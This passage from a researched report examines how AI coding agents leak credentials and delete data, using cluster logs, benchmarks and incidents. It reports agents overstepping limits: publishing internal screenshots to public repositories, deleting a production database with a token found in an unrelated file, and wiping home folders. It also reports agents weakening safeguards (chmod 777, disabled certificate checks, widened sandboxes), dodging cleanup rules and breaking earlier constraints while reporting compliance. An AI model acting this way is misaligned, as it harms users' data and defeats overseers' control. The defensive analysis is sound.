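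Anthropic planned to prototype basic secret scanning and a change to make auto mode catch these cases, but gave no date. Its changelog lists no such fix in its early November entries, up to the 10th. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) also lists none in its notes for version 2.1.335, which appeared in early December. A release in between could have included one. To check an installed version, a user can permanently approve a harmless command containing a made-up password and then look for the password in the settings file.

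### Keys in MCP configuration

Claude Code's users put secrets in the permissions file by accident, but people often put them in MCP configuration on purpose, as in this example:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "payments": {
      "command": "payments-mcp",
      "env": { "PAYMENTS_API_KEY": "pay_live_EXAMPLE_4821" }
    }
  }
}
```

If a team commits an MCP configuration file that contains a key so that everyone gets the same tools, everyone also gets the key. In its study of 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. The true number is probably higher, because software can't automatically check some kinds of secret, such as a password for a server it can't reach. GitGuardian doesn't give the number of files it searched, so these figures don't show how often such a file contains a secret.

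GitGuardian attributes much of the problem to popular setup guides that show keys in the configuration. Some guides put the key in a command-line argument or inside a connection string, which is a database address that includes the password. On a shared computer, other users may also be able to see a key passed as a command-line argument in the list of running programs. An MCP server can run for the whole session, so the key may be visible for hours, rather than the second or so that the `curl` request in the payment example takes.

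### Skills that print secrets

Skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, also spread secrets, because people publish them for others to install. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* is based on a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, from 12 February 2026. The researchers drew a stratified random sample of 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. They narrowed these down in three steps:

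1. They searched the descriptions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates.
2. They ran the candidates in a sandbox with dummy credentials and monitored what the skills did, including their network traffic. This flagged 1,427.
3. Three reviewers classified the flagged skills by hand and confirmed a problem in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

Of the 520 skills, 437 were careless and 83 were malicious. Only 107, or 0.6% of the sample, contained a hardcoded credential. Far more often, a script printed a secret for debugging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that the researchers classed as vulnerabilities rather than attacks. When an agent runs the script, debugging output that might otherwise be visible only to the person at the terminal also goes to the model provider and perhaps into a transcript.

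The study describes 89.6% of the leaked credentials as immediately exploitable, but this figure counts skills (466 of 520). The researchers tested the skills with dummy credentials, which shows that the leaks work in practice but not that services still accepted the real keys in published skills. The figure therefore isn't comparable with GitGuardian's 8.8%.

The researchers also found signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the hardcoded cases. Coding agents may have written many of the keys into the skills, or AI assistance may just be common among people who write skills. Interpreting the figure requires a comparison with skills that have no hardcoded key.

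### Saved transcripts

Claude Code saves its transcripts, like the one that recorded the payment key, under `~/.claude/projects/` in the user's home folder, according to AI Productivity's *Claude Code Stores Sensitive Data in Plaintext Session Files*. An ordinary commit doesn't include them because the folder is outside the project, but they can still leak through a backup or a repository where a developer keeps settings from the home folder.

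Some tools save conversations inside the project instead. SpecStory, for example, saves AI coding chats to a `.specstory/` folder, which can be included when someone commits the whole project. Apiiro's total includes secrets from committed transcripts, but IT Post doesn't list them separately in its breakdown. If each of the 298 shared settings files contained at least one secret of its own, transcripts and other places together account for at most 128 of the 2,539.

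Transcripts stored on a laptop can expose secrets if malware infects it. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud, an attack that spread through software packages. It found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets, an average of about nine per secret. Most of the machines (59%) were CI runners, and the data doesn't separate copies made by agents from other copies. Still, deleting one `.env` file may leave the same key in several other places.

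### Screenshots and other uploads

Agents can also expose material by uploading it. Developers often ask for a screenshot to prove that a change to a page works. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line. Glow Labs, a security research group, found that some agents worked around this by posting the images in public repositories.

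*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports Glow Labs' finding that developers at more than 300 organisations had posted more than 13,000 internal images to over 900 repositories. One developer, at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, asked an agent to check a fix to a billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots showing a utility company's billing records.

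Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5, using a test version of Minesweeper in a private repository. The agent couldn't attach its screenshots, reasoned that it had to host them elsewhere, and created a public repository to do so. The test involved no prompt injection, so the agent overreached during ordinary work.

The practice can spread within a company. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running `gitshot`, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large ones, the agent had found the tool.

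Glow Labs counted internal images, not credentials, so its total can't be added to the others. Nobody has counted how many organisations' agents handled screenshots safely, so the rate of such leaks is unknown. Some of these leaks are harder to repair than a leaked key, since a company can't revoke a customer's billing record. They are also harder to notice, because in 93% of cases the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub organisation, and a scanner that reads only text would miss a password in a picture.

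The harness can also upload files without any instruction from the model. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* reports that a security researcher captured traffic from Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found it sending entire git repositories to cloud storage. A dummy API key and database password from a `.env` file appeared in the traffic unredacted. This is one observation of one product, so it doesn't show how often such uploads happen. Ignore rules for git or npm would not control them.

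### Files to inspect and exclude

Cornelißen recommends treating agents' folders like `.env`, as places where secrets may collect. For someone setting up or checking a project, these are the main ones:

| File or folder | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Approved commands containing passwords, tokens or connection strings | Delete those rules and exclude the file from git and packages |
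| `.claude/settings.json` | The same, in a file that teams share on purpose | Keep it in git, but only without secrets |
| `.mcp.json` and other MCP configuration | Keys in `env` values, arguments and addresses | Replace each key with a reference, or exclude the file |
| `.cursor/`, `.gemini/`, `.specstory/` | Settings and saved conversations from other tools | Exclude whatever the team doesn't need to share |
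| Agents' memory and handover notes | Secrets copied from an earlier session | Remove the secrets and exclude the notes |
| Skill folders | Hardcoded keys and scripts that print secrets | Correct them before sharing |
| `~/.claude/projects/` | Transcripts with command output and file contents | Keep it out of shared backups and delete what is no longer needed |

A search should also cover public repositories under employees' personal accounts, including releases or tags named `_gitshot`. A contributor to the security site ironPeak, who had committed a settings file full of secrets, released *claudleak* to do part of this search. The tool checks a GitHub user's or organisation's repositories for AI tools' configuration files, and can limit its results to credentials it has verified.

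Two commands show whether git has recorded the local settings file:

```
git ls-files .claude/
git log --all --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json
```

If the first command lists the file, git is tracking it now. If the second prints any commits, the file is in the history. Running `npm pack --dry-run` before publishing to npm lists the files the archive would contain.

Adding the settings file to `.gitignore` works only if git isn't tracking the file yet. If it is, the developer must also run `git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json`, which stops the tracking but leaves the file on the disk. The next commit will then omit the file, but earlier commits keep it, as they would keep the key hardcoded in the payment test. Apiiro found 734 secrets that remained only in older versions like these.

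Owners can rewrite the repository's history to remove the file, but that doesn't change copies others have already made. Apiiro found 211 forks (copies of a repository under another account) that still held the same secrets as the 74 repositories they came from. A published npm archive is just as hard to withdraw, because marking a version as deprecated doesn't delete it. The owner should therefore replace every secret the file has ever contained before cleaning up.

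## What agents do with a shell in ordinary work

In the Minesweeper test, an agent published screenshots during a routine task with no attacker involved. A single test can't show how common such overreach is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, can't either, because it lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but nobody knows how many sessions went well over the same period. Measuring how often it happens requires a record of everything many agents did over weeks of real work, ideally alongside a record of what people did on the same machines.

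Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) collected such a record for *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, using a high-performance computing (HPC) cluster at Harvard with more than 1,740 computers that run scientists' jobs. The scientists log in to separate shared machines, called login nodes, to edit files and submit jobs to a queue. The logs cover 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 people submitted about 7.1 million jobs. People who ran coding agents, mainly Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot, made up 19.5% of users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs.

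### Telling agents from people

An agent on the cluster works under its user's account, so the account name doesn't show which of them issued a command. The researchers instead traced each command back through its parent processes. Every process (a running program) on Linux has a parent, the process that started it. They counted a command as an agent's if the chain of parents led back to a known harness, and as a person's if it led back to an interactive terminal with no harness on the way. They left out all other commands.

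The study recorded processes by taking a full snapshot of each login node every five minutes and running a lighter monitor that read the process list five times a second. The monitor has only about a one in ten chance of catching a command that finishes in a fiftieth of a second, so the counts below are minimums. The study argues that this works like random sampling and shouldn't bias the results. That is true if agents' and people's commands take about equally long, but the monitor is more likely to catch large deletions, because deleting one small file takes milliseconds and deleting a large folder can take minutes.

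People who use agents may also differ from those who don't. If they write more software, for instance, they would probably delete more files even without an agent.

### Deletions, kills and resets

Zheng and colleagues counted three kinds of destructive or clean-up command. `rm -f` deletes files without asking for confirmation. A process kill stops a running program. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, and `git clean -fd` deletes files that git isn't tracking.

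| Command | Who ran it | Times | Users | Times per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -f` | Agents | 23,655 | 235 | 100.7 |
| | People | 5,458 | 306 | 17.8 |
| Process kill | Agents | 5,612 | 140 | 40.1 |
| | People | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` | Agents | 1,726 | 209 | 8.3 |
| | People | 141 | 31 | 4.5 |

Agents ran `rm -f` 5.6 times as often per user as people did, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were more reckless, because they also issued commands faster. Their median was 3.53 commands a minute, against 0.17 for people, or 20.8 times the rate. Dividing 5.6 by 20.8 gives 0.27, so a given command from an agent would be only about a quarter as likely to be `rm -f` as one from a person.

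That division makes the agents look better than it should. The per-user figures seem to cover only users who ran the command at least once, since the number of users changes from row to row, and a far smaller share of people than of agents' users did so. Totals avoid this problem. Agents ran `rm -f` 4.3 times as often as people in total, so if they ran more than 4.3 times as many commands of all kinds, an agent's command was less likely than a person's to be `rm -f`.

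Zheng and colleagues don't give the total number of commands, but it can be roughly estimated from their other figures. If the 19.5% applies to the 1,611 people who submitted jobs, about 314 of them used agents and 1,297 did not. With equal hours of activity, agents would have run about 20.8 × 314 / 1,297 = 5.0 times as many commands as people. An agent's command would then have been about as likely as a person's to be `rm -f` (4.3 / 5.0 = 0.9) and about 2.4 times as likely to be a git reset or clean. Agents also worked through nights and weekends, so they probably ran more commands than this, which would lower both ratios. Because the estimate also treats a median rate as an average, it is useful only for showing how much these ratios depend on how many commands each group ran.

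The commands aren't quite comparable either. People often type plain `rm`, which deletes the same file but isn't in the table, whereas an agent has reason to add `-f` because nobody may be there to answer a confirmation prompt. The gap in process kills is probably inflated too, because the common shell bash has a built-in `kill` that starts no new process for the monitor to record, and people also stop programs by pressing Ctrl+C. Agents use version control more than people do on this cluster, so a fairer comparison would be the share of git commands that discard work.

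The Harvard figures therefore don't show that an agent's command is more likely to be destructive than a person's. To find out, researchers would need to know how many commands each group ran over the same period and what each deletion removed. Most of the 23,655 deletions may have been routine cleanup, such as an agent removing a temporary file it had just made. The harm from a deletion depends on whether the user wanted the file, whether the agent had created it and whether another copy existed.

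The risk of giving an agent a shell depends on how many commands it runs as well as the risk per command. An agent that is as careful as its user but runs commands twenty times as fast will make twenty times as many mistakes an hour. It may also get more done in that hour, but the study doesn't measure mistakes per finished task.

### Deleting with an empty variable

One of the study's figures does indicate plain error. When deleting a folder, agents sometimes write its location as a variable, as in `rm -rf $VAR/`, and in 3.5% of these commands the variable had no value. The shell replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the command becomes `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine.

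Current Linux versions of `rm` refuse that exact request. They don't refuse `rm -rf $VAR/*`, which deletes every top-level folder it has permission to delete when `$VAR` is empty. An ordinary account can't delete system files, but it can delete its user's own files and anything in shared project folders where it has write permission. Zheng and colleagues mention such damage as a possibility but don't report that it happened. They also don't give the number of uses behind the 3.5% or a comparable figure for people.

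Agents are probably prone to this mistake because of how harnesses run commands. Each tool call runs in a fresh process, as the study notes, so a variable that the agent sets in one command may be gone by the next. A small change makes the command safe:

```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"        # becomes rm -rf / if BUILD_DIR is unset
rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}/"    # stops with an error instead
```

### Weakening safeguards to finish a task

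When something blocked an agent, such as a permission error or a missing package, it sometimes removed the safeguard instead of fixing the cause. Zheng and colleagues saw agents do the following:

- run `chmod 777`, which lets every account on the machine read and change a file
- switch off certificate verification, so that a program no longer checks whether it is talking to the right server
- add `--trusted-host`, which does the same for downloads of Python packages
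- pipe `curl` into a shell, which runs a downloaded script before anyone has read it
- retry a failed command with `sudo`, which asks for administrator rights
- widen their own sandbox

Some of these actions can expose a secret directly. Running `chmod 777` on a `.env` file lets other users of the machine read the keys if they can reach the folder. Turning off certificate verification can let an impostor server collect the token that a program sends to log in.

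Agents also broke the cluster's rules. Some updated the dates on old files so that the automatic clean-up would not delete them, and others ran heavy computations on the shared login nodes. One agent started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. A harmless request such as "serve the results" can lead to this, because the agent may start Jupyter, a notebook program that runs code from the browser, and make it listen on `0.0.0.0`, which accepts connections from other machines.

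The study shows that agents take these actions in real work without an attacker prompting them. It doesn't measure how often they do so or compare agents with people, who certainly do such things too (`chmod 777` is a notorious quick fix).

In the same logs, 77.2% of agent users had an agent fetch something from outside the cluster. Cloning a repository or installing a package was much more common (58.1% of agent users) than running a web search (15.6%). Any of this material could contain a prompt injection, but the study did not count attacks.

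### How keys escape from commands

Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys in about three weeks. They don't report how many were valid, how many users they belonged to or how many keys people exposed by hand in the same period, so the figure is a count of opportunities for theft on one cluster and can't be used as a rate. They reported the security problems they found to those responsible.

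On a shared machine, as with the `curl` request in the payment example, other users can see a key on the command line in the list of running processes. The study's own monitor read this list five times a second, and a thief with an ordinary account could do much the same. (Administrators can hide other users' processes with a setting called `hidepid`.)

An agent can expose a key this way even when the command it writes looks clean:

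```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENTS_API_KEY" https://api.payments.example/charges
```

When an agent uses `$PAYMENTS_API_KEY` in a `curl` header, the shell replaces the variable's name with its value before starting `curl`. The process list then shows the full key, but the transcript shows only the name, so someone reviewing it would see nothing wrong. A process's environment variables are better protected, since normally only the same account and administrators can read them. It is therefore safer to have `curl` read the header from a private file with `-H @headers.txt`.

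A token inside a `git clone` address stays in the process list until the download finishes, which can take minutes for a large repository. Git then saves the address, including the token, in the project's `.git/config` file.

Bash saves the commands a person types to a history file in the home folder, so keys also collect there. The shells that a harness starts usually keep no history. An agent's command gets into the history mainly if the user copies and runs it, or if the harness sends it as typed input to a persistent terminal session.

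Debugging creates further copies of a secret. The shell option `set -x` prints each command after the shell has filled in the variables, and `curl -v` prints the headers it sends, which often include the token. Both are sensible when a request fails, but they undo the benefit of keeping the key in a variable. On a cluster, the output may also remain for a long time where colleagues can read it. Harvard's scheduler, Slurm, copies the user's environment variables into each job by default. If an agent adds `env` to a job script to see why the job fails, the job writes all of those variables to an output file on shared storage.

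Zheng and colleagues point out that agents then tend to spread what they print to files, repositories and requests to the model provider. Knostic, which sells a tool for preventing such leaks, describes a case similar to the invented payment test. Knostic's chief executive, Gadi Evron, was working with Claude Code in an isolated test environment when the agent put his Gemini API key in a test file and uploaded the file to a branch of the project.

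Long sessions leave credentials exposed for longer. On the Harvard cluster, the median age of agent processes was 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 days for people's processes. If a password is in the terminal's environment when the harness starts, the agent's commands may still be able to read it a week later.

### The agent that could not find its configuration

An environment dump, in which a program prints all its environment variables, can begin with an innocent search for one setting. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords, including production passwords, along with HR tokens. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

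The November 2026 TechRadar article says that the agent admitted the leak, but such an admission is weak evidence. A model asked about its past actions writes a plausible account from whatever is in its context, so the commands in the log are a better guide. TechRadar also tagged the story with AI Scout, a product from the security company NordLayer. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that AI Scout shows companies their staff's AI tools, prompts and agents. If the account came from NordLayer, its source benefits from such stories.

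The behaviour is still believable, because looking at the environment is a reasonable next step. Many programs read a setting from a file and fall back on an environment variable if the file is missing. But harmless settings and secrets are stored together. Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos* criticises `.env` files for combining ordinary application settings with highly sensitive cloud tokens. An agent that needs only the name of a database server also gets the password if it prints everything.

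It could ask for less:

```
env                  # prints every name and value
compgen -e           # in bash, prints only the names
printenv DB_HOST     # prints one value
```

The popular alternative `env | cut -d= -f1` is meant to print only the names of environment variables, but if a variable holds a private key that spans several lines, the command prints most of the key.

The repetition across ten sessions also fits the Harvard data. Within a session, agents learned from failure better than people did. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But they did not carry those lessons over to later sessions. Of the agent users who had failures, 57% had at least one that recurred in the same way on a separate occasion, with a median gap of 9.1 hours. Those figures are for failed jobs, not leaks, but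 the cause would be the same. If a user tells an agent on Monday not to print the environment, the agent that starts on Tuesday won't have that instruction unless it is in a file that the harness loads each time.

### Benchmarks with planted secrets

Logs of real work seldom show whether a secret reached anyone, but benchmark designers can plant a false secret and monitor the places where it might go. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 risky tasks, each in its own container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs). Tasks can include synthetic credentials and local servers that stand in for the outside world. If a false key appears in a server's records, the agent has leaked it, even if the transcript doesn't show the leak. In one example from the paper, a package's installation script sends out credentials. The agent sees only a successful installation,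 but the server's records show that the credentials arrived.

All of these tasks contain a trap, so the results aren't rates for ordinary work. In the indirect tasks, the trap is in a file, a search result or a command's output. In the direct tasks, the user's own request includes the harmful step, which is closer to ordinary work because users do ask for unwise things. In one direct task, the user asks for internal support files to be downloadable without a login and gives a business reason. Some developers would say an agent that complies has done its job.

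Each risky task has a harmless version, and a task counts only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four attempts, so that an agent doesn't look safe because it is incompetent. The agent then tries the risky version four times, and the task is marked harmful if any run causes harm. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did verified harm on 20.9% of tasks. Its average rate per run must be between 5.2%, if each of those tasks had one harmful run out of four, and 20.9%, if all four runs were harmful.

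The harm covers nine types of risk, including leaking sensitive data and destroying protected data. Others, such as misreporting what the agent did, have little to do with secrets. When Feng and colleagues compared models, they found the largest improvements in avoiding destructive operations and untrusted code. They ran Claude Code without permission checks and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, so the results describe agents with those protections off.

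*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in three harnesses on 101 command-line tasks, in conditions closer to a normal working day. A scripted user reveals requirements gradually, changes some of them and decides whether to authorise risky steps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to bundle up sensitive files as if this were routine. In one sample run, the agent protected a planted secret but dropped a required feature because of a claim it hadn't checked.

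RealCLI's safety score, from 0 to 100, measures whether the agent leaves the user in control of destructive, sensitive or unauthorised operations. The agent earns credit for a scenario only if it passes every check in at least 75% of the tasks where that scenario comes up. An agent that scores 0 therefore missed this threshold in every scenario, but may still have behaved safely in some tasks.

Five models appear in both benchmarks. Lower is better for harm and higher is better for safety:

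| Model | V³AST-Bench harm, Claude Code | V³AST-Bench harm, Codex | RealCLI safety, Claude Code | RealCLI safety, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% | not tested | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.3% | 24.3% | 33 | 67 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.0% | 43.6% | 27 | 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.7% | 77.0% | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 63.6% | 10 | 0 |

The two benchmarks gave fairly similar results, although different teams built them from different tasks. In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max ranked first on both, and GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on both. The newer Claude Opus 5, which only RealCLI tested, scored 43 in Claude Code and 60 in Codex. Neither benchmark's scores show how often secrets leaked, because both combine leaks with other kinds of harm.

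Results depend heavily on the harness. GLM-5.3 did harm on 77.0% of tasks in Codex but on 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness, so a test of a model in one harness is weak evidence about its behaviour in another. Feng and colleagues trace some failures to Codex's instructions, which tell the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In the task about support files, Kimi K3 recognised that the change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously didn't allow it to ask a question, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, it decided that autonomy didn't override safety, and stopped.

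RealCLI also suggests why an agent may stop following an early warning about secrets. The models passed 98.8% of the scenarios in which the user changed requirements several times, but only 54.4% of those that tested whether they kept to an earlier constraint. This failure can be invisible in the conversation, since agents passed every communication check in 53.3% of the cases where the finished work broke a constraint and Liu and colleagues could also check what the agent had said about it. The agent that built the physician's Gemini key into a web page had likewise confirmed its safety instructions in writing.

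Completing a task doesn't show that the agent worked safely. Of the runs that completed the task with the scripted user, 91.0% failed at least one check on how the agent worked with that user.

### What to look for in one's own logs

The most useful log records every process as it starts, with the full command line, the parent process and the time. On Linux, the audit system can produce one, as can tools based on eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Zheng and colleagues mention eBPF as a more efficient alternative to their own method. The log includes the very short commands that their monitor missed, and the chain of parent processes can be used to distinguish the agent's commands from the user's. It will also contain every secret that appears on a command line, so few people should have access to it and the team should delete old entries.

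Transcripts are easier to get because the harness already keeps them. They show commands as the model wrote them, before the shell fills in variables, but they also include the output, so the two kinds of log reveal different leaks.

| Sign in the log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| `Authorization:` headers, `--password` or an address with a token in a command line | Other accounts on the machine may have seen the secret |
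| `env`, `printenv` without a name, `cat .env`, `set -x`, `curl -v` | The output may contain secrets, and the model provider received it |
| `rm -rf` with a variable in the path | An unset variable changes what the command deletes |
| `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd` | The user may have lost uncommitted work |
| `chmod 777`, `curl -k`, `verify=False`, `--trusted-host`, `sudo` | The agent may have removed a safeguard to get past an error |
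| `0.0.0.0` in a command that starts a server | Other machines may be able to connect |

A person can search Claude Code's transcripts for two of the commonest patterns with this command:

```
grep -rlE 'Bearer [A-Za-z0-9_-]{16}|://[^/@ ]+:[^/@ ]+@' ~/.claude/projects/
```

The `-l` option makes `grep` print only the names of matching files. Without it, the search would print the secrets again, perhaps into an agent's context.

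To get a rate, a team also needs to count all the commands that the agent and the team's own people ran over the same weeks. For deletions, the team can draw a random sample and check whether the agent had created each file in the same session and, if not, whether the user wanted the file gone. The sample needs to be large, because even if none of 300 deletions removed anything the user wanted, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Among the Harvard users whose agents ran `rm -f`, the agents did so about 100 times per user in under four weeks. At that pace, a 1% rate would mean about one unwanted deletion per user per month.

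## Cases in which agents deleted data

Users and companies have described some unwanted deletions in enough detail to reconstruct them. The Information reported an early case from July 2025, in which the coding service Replit deleted a customer's database without permission. In most later cases, the user had asked the agent to tidy, copy or repair something, and the agent deleted data as a step towards doing so.

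### Wrong paths

A mistyped path can do a lot of damage because the operating system lets an agent delete anything its user could. The Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* describes Claude Code running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` after being asked to clean up packages in an old repository. The first three targets are project folders, but `~/` is the user's home folder, which holds their documents, saved passwords and Claude Code's own login. `rm` doesn't move files to the Trash, so the user couldn't restore them from there.

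Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a bug report from November 2025 in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced `~` with the path of the home folder before running `rm`, so the command targeted the home folder. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the right folder.

At least two more developers lost their home folders in August 2026. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that deleted the home folder after mistaking it for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a "variable collision" caused the deletion, which normally means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

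An unset variable can also point a delete command at the wrong place. This example shows the effect without deleting anything, since `printf` only prints the list of targets:

```
BUILD_DIR=build
printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*    # build/app.js, build/style.css
unset BUILD_DIR
printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*    # /bin, /etc, /home, /usr ...
```

A delete command in place of `printf` would receive the same list. The safer form `${BUILD_DIR:?}` prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a collision, where the variable is set to the wrong value. A cleanup script should therefore also resolve the full path of its target and stop if that path is outside the folder it is meant to empty.

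### A link out of the folder

An agent can delete the wrong files even when the path it uses is correct. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a case from September 2026, in which a developer working on Windows asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first.

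The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. If, for example, `mirror\data` is a junction to `project\data`, a script that opens `mirror\data` and deletes each file inside deletes the originals in `project\data`.

The agent's script followed the junctions and emptied the folders they pointed to, leaving the junctions themselves in place. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, too fast for anyone to have stopped it in time. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live project files. A permission prompt might not have helped either, because it would typically show the command that starts the script, not the files the script will affect.

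The script also damaged the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The history could not be recovered, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Antipov reports no reply from Anthropic.

The evidence is one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. The mechanism is entirely plausible, though, and easy to guard against. This PowerShell command lists the links in a folder, so that a user can check for them before a deletion:

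```
Get-ChildItem mirror -Recurse -Force -Attributes ReparsePoint
```

On Windows, running `rmdir` on a junction removes the link but not the files it points to. On Linux, `rm -r` treats symbolic links the same way, but a script that an agent writes to go through folders and delete their contents may follow the links and delete the files they point to.

### A rebuild in production

Developers usually separate production, the live system that customers use, from staging, a copy used for testing. Deleting and rebuilding a broken staging environment is often a sensible repair, but doing the same in production takes the service offline for customers.

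Cyera summarises a press report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment at Amazon's cloud business while troubleshooting. This caused an outage of about 13 hours in the systems customers use to analyse their cloud costs, but no data loss was reported.

Amazon publicly disputed that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Both accounts can be true, since the access controls allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent chose to do so as a repair. Amazon's explanation is more useful for prevention, because a company can fix its access controls but can't be sure what repair an agent will choose.

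### A token that could delete a database

The best-documented case is that of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account as a customer of the hosting company Railway, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account.

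On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and used `curl` to send Railway this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
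```

The instruction identified the disk only by a number, with no indication of whether the disk belonged to staging or production, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. The disk held the production database, which was deleted in nine seconds, apparently along with its backups.

Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Crane describes a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains. Abdelwahab describes a long-lived token with access to everything in the account. These are probably the same token. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, which contradicts the accounts of both companies involved. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. According to Crane, nobody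 made that decision. The agent was working in staging and got into production with a token that someone had left on the disk.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single project and even a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Even these narrower tokens don't seem to restrict which operations the holder can perform within a project or environment, so a token created to manage production domains might still have been able to delete a production disk.

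The loss was temporary. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups with the volume, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that restoring it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

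Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same API call and asked whether any snapshot survived. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Crane's post about the PocketOS deletion had more than 6.8 million views.

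Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its API and announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) a week after the incident. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no reply from either.

Crane had wanted a stricter confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. That would have prevented this deletion, but it would also interrupt automated scripts that rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request, the behaviour Abdelwahab defends. A delay lets those scripts keep running and still gives the owner time to notice a mistake.

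### Finding the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this reply as a confession and bases part of the case against Cursor on it.

The agent's explanation is poor evidence of the cause, like the agent's admission in the TechRadar story about leaked passwords. Readers can check some of its statements against the log, which will contain no lookup request if the agent never checked which environment the volume belonged to. But no log can confirm that the agent "guessed", and the agent might have given a different reason if asked a different question. The same caution applies to the backup case, in which the agent explained the loss of a home folder with "Sorry, typo".

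Human investigators can also blame the wrong program. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes by running `git reset --hard`. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, lists what looked like thorough evidence:

- Git's own log had more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals.
- The user changed a file, waited, and watched the change disappear.
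- Git's lock files appeared at the moment of each reset.
- Claude Code seemed to be the only program touching the repository.

The user later found the real cause of the resets, a tool they had written themselves and left running for a test. They could easily have ruled out the agent sooner by stopping it for ten minutes and checking whether the resets continued.

### Why incident lists give no rate

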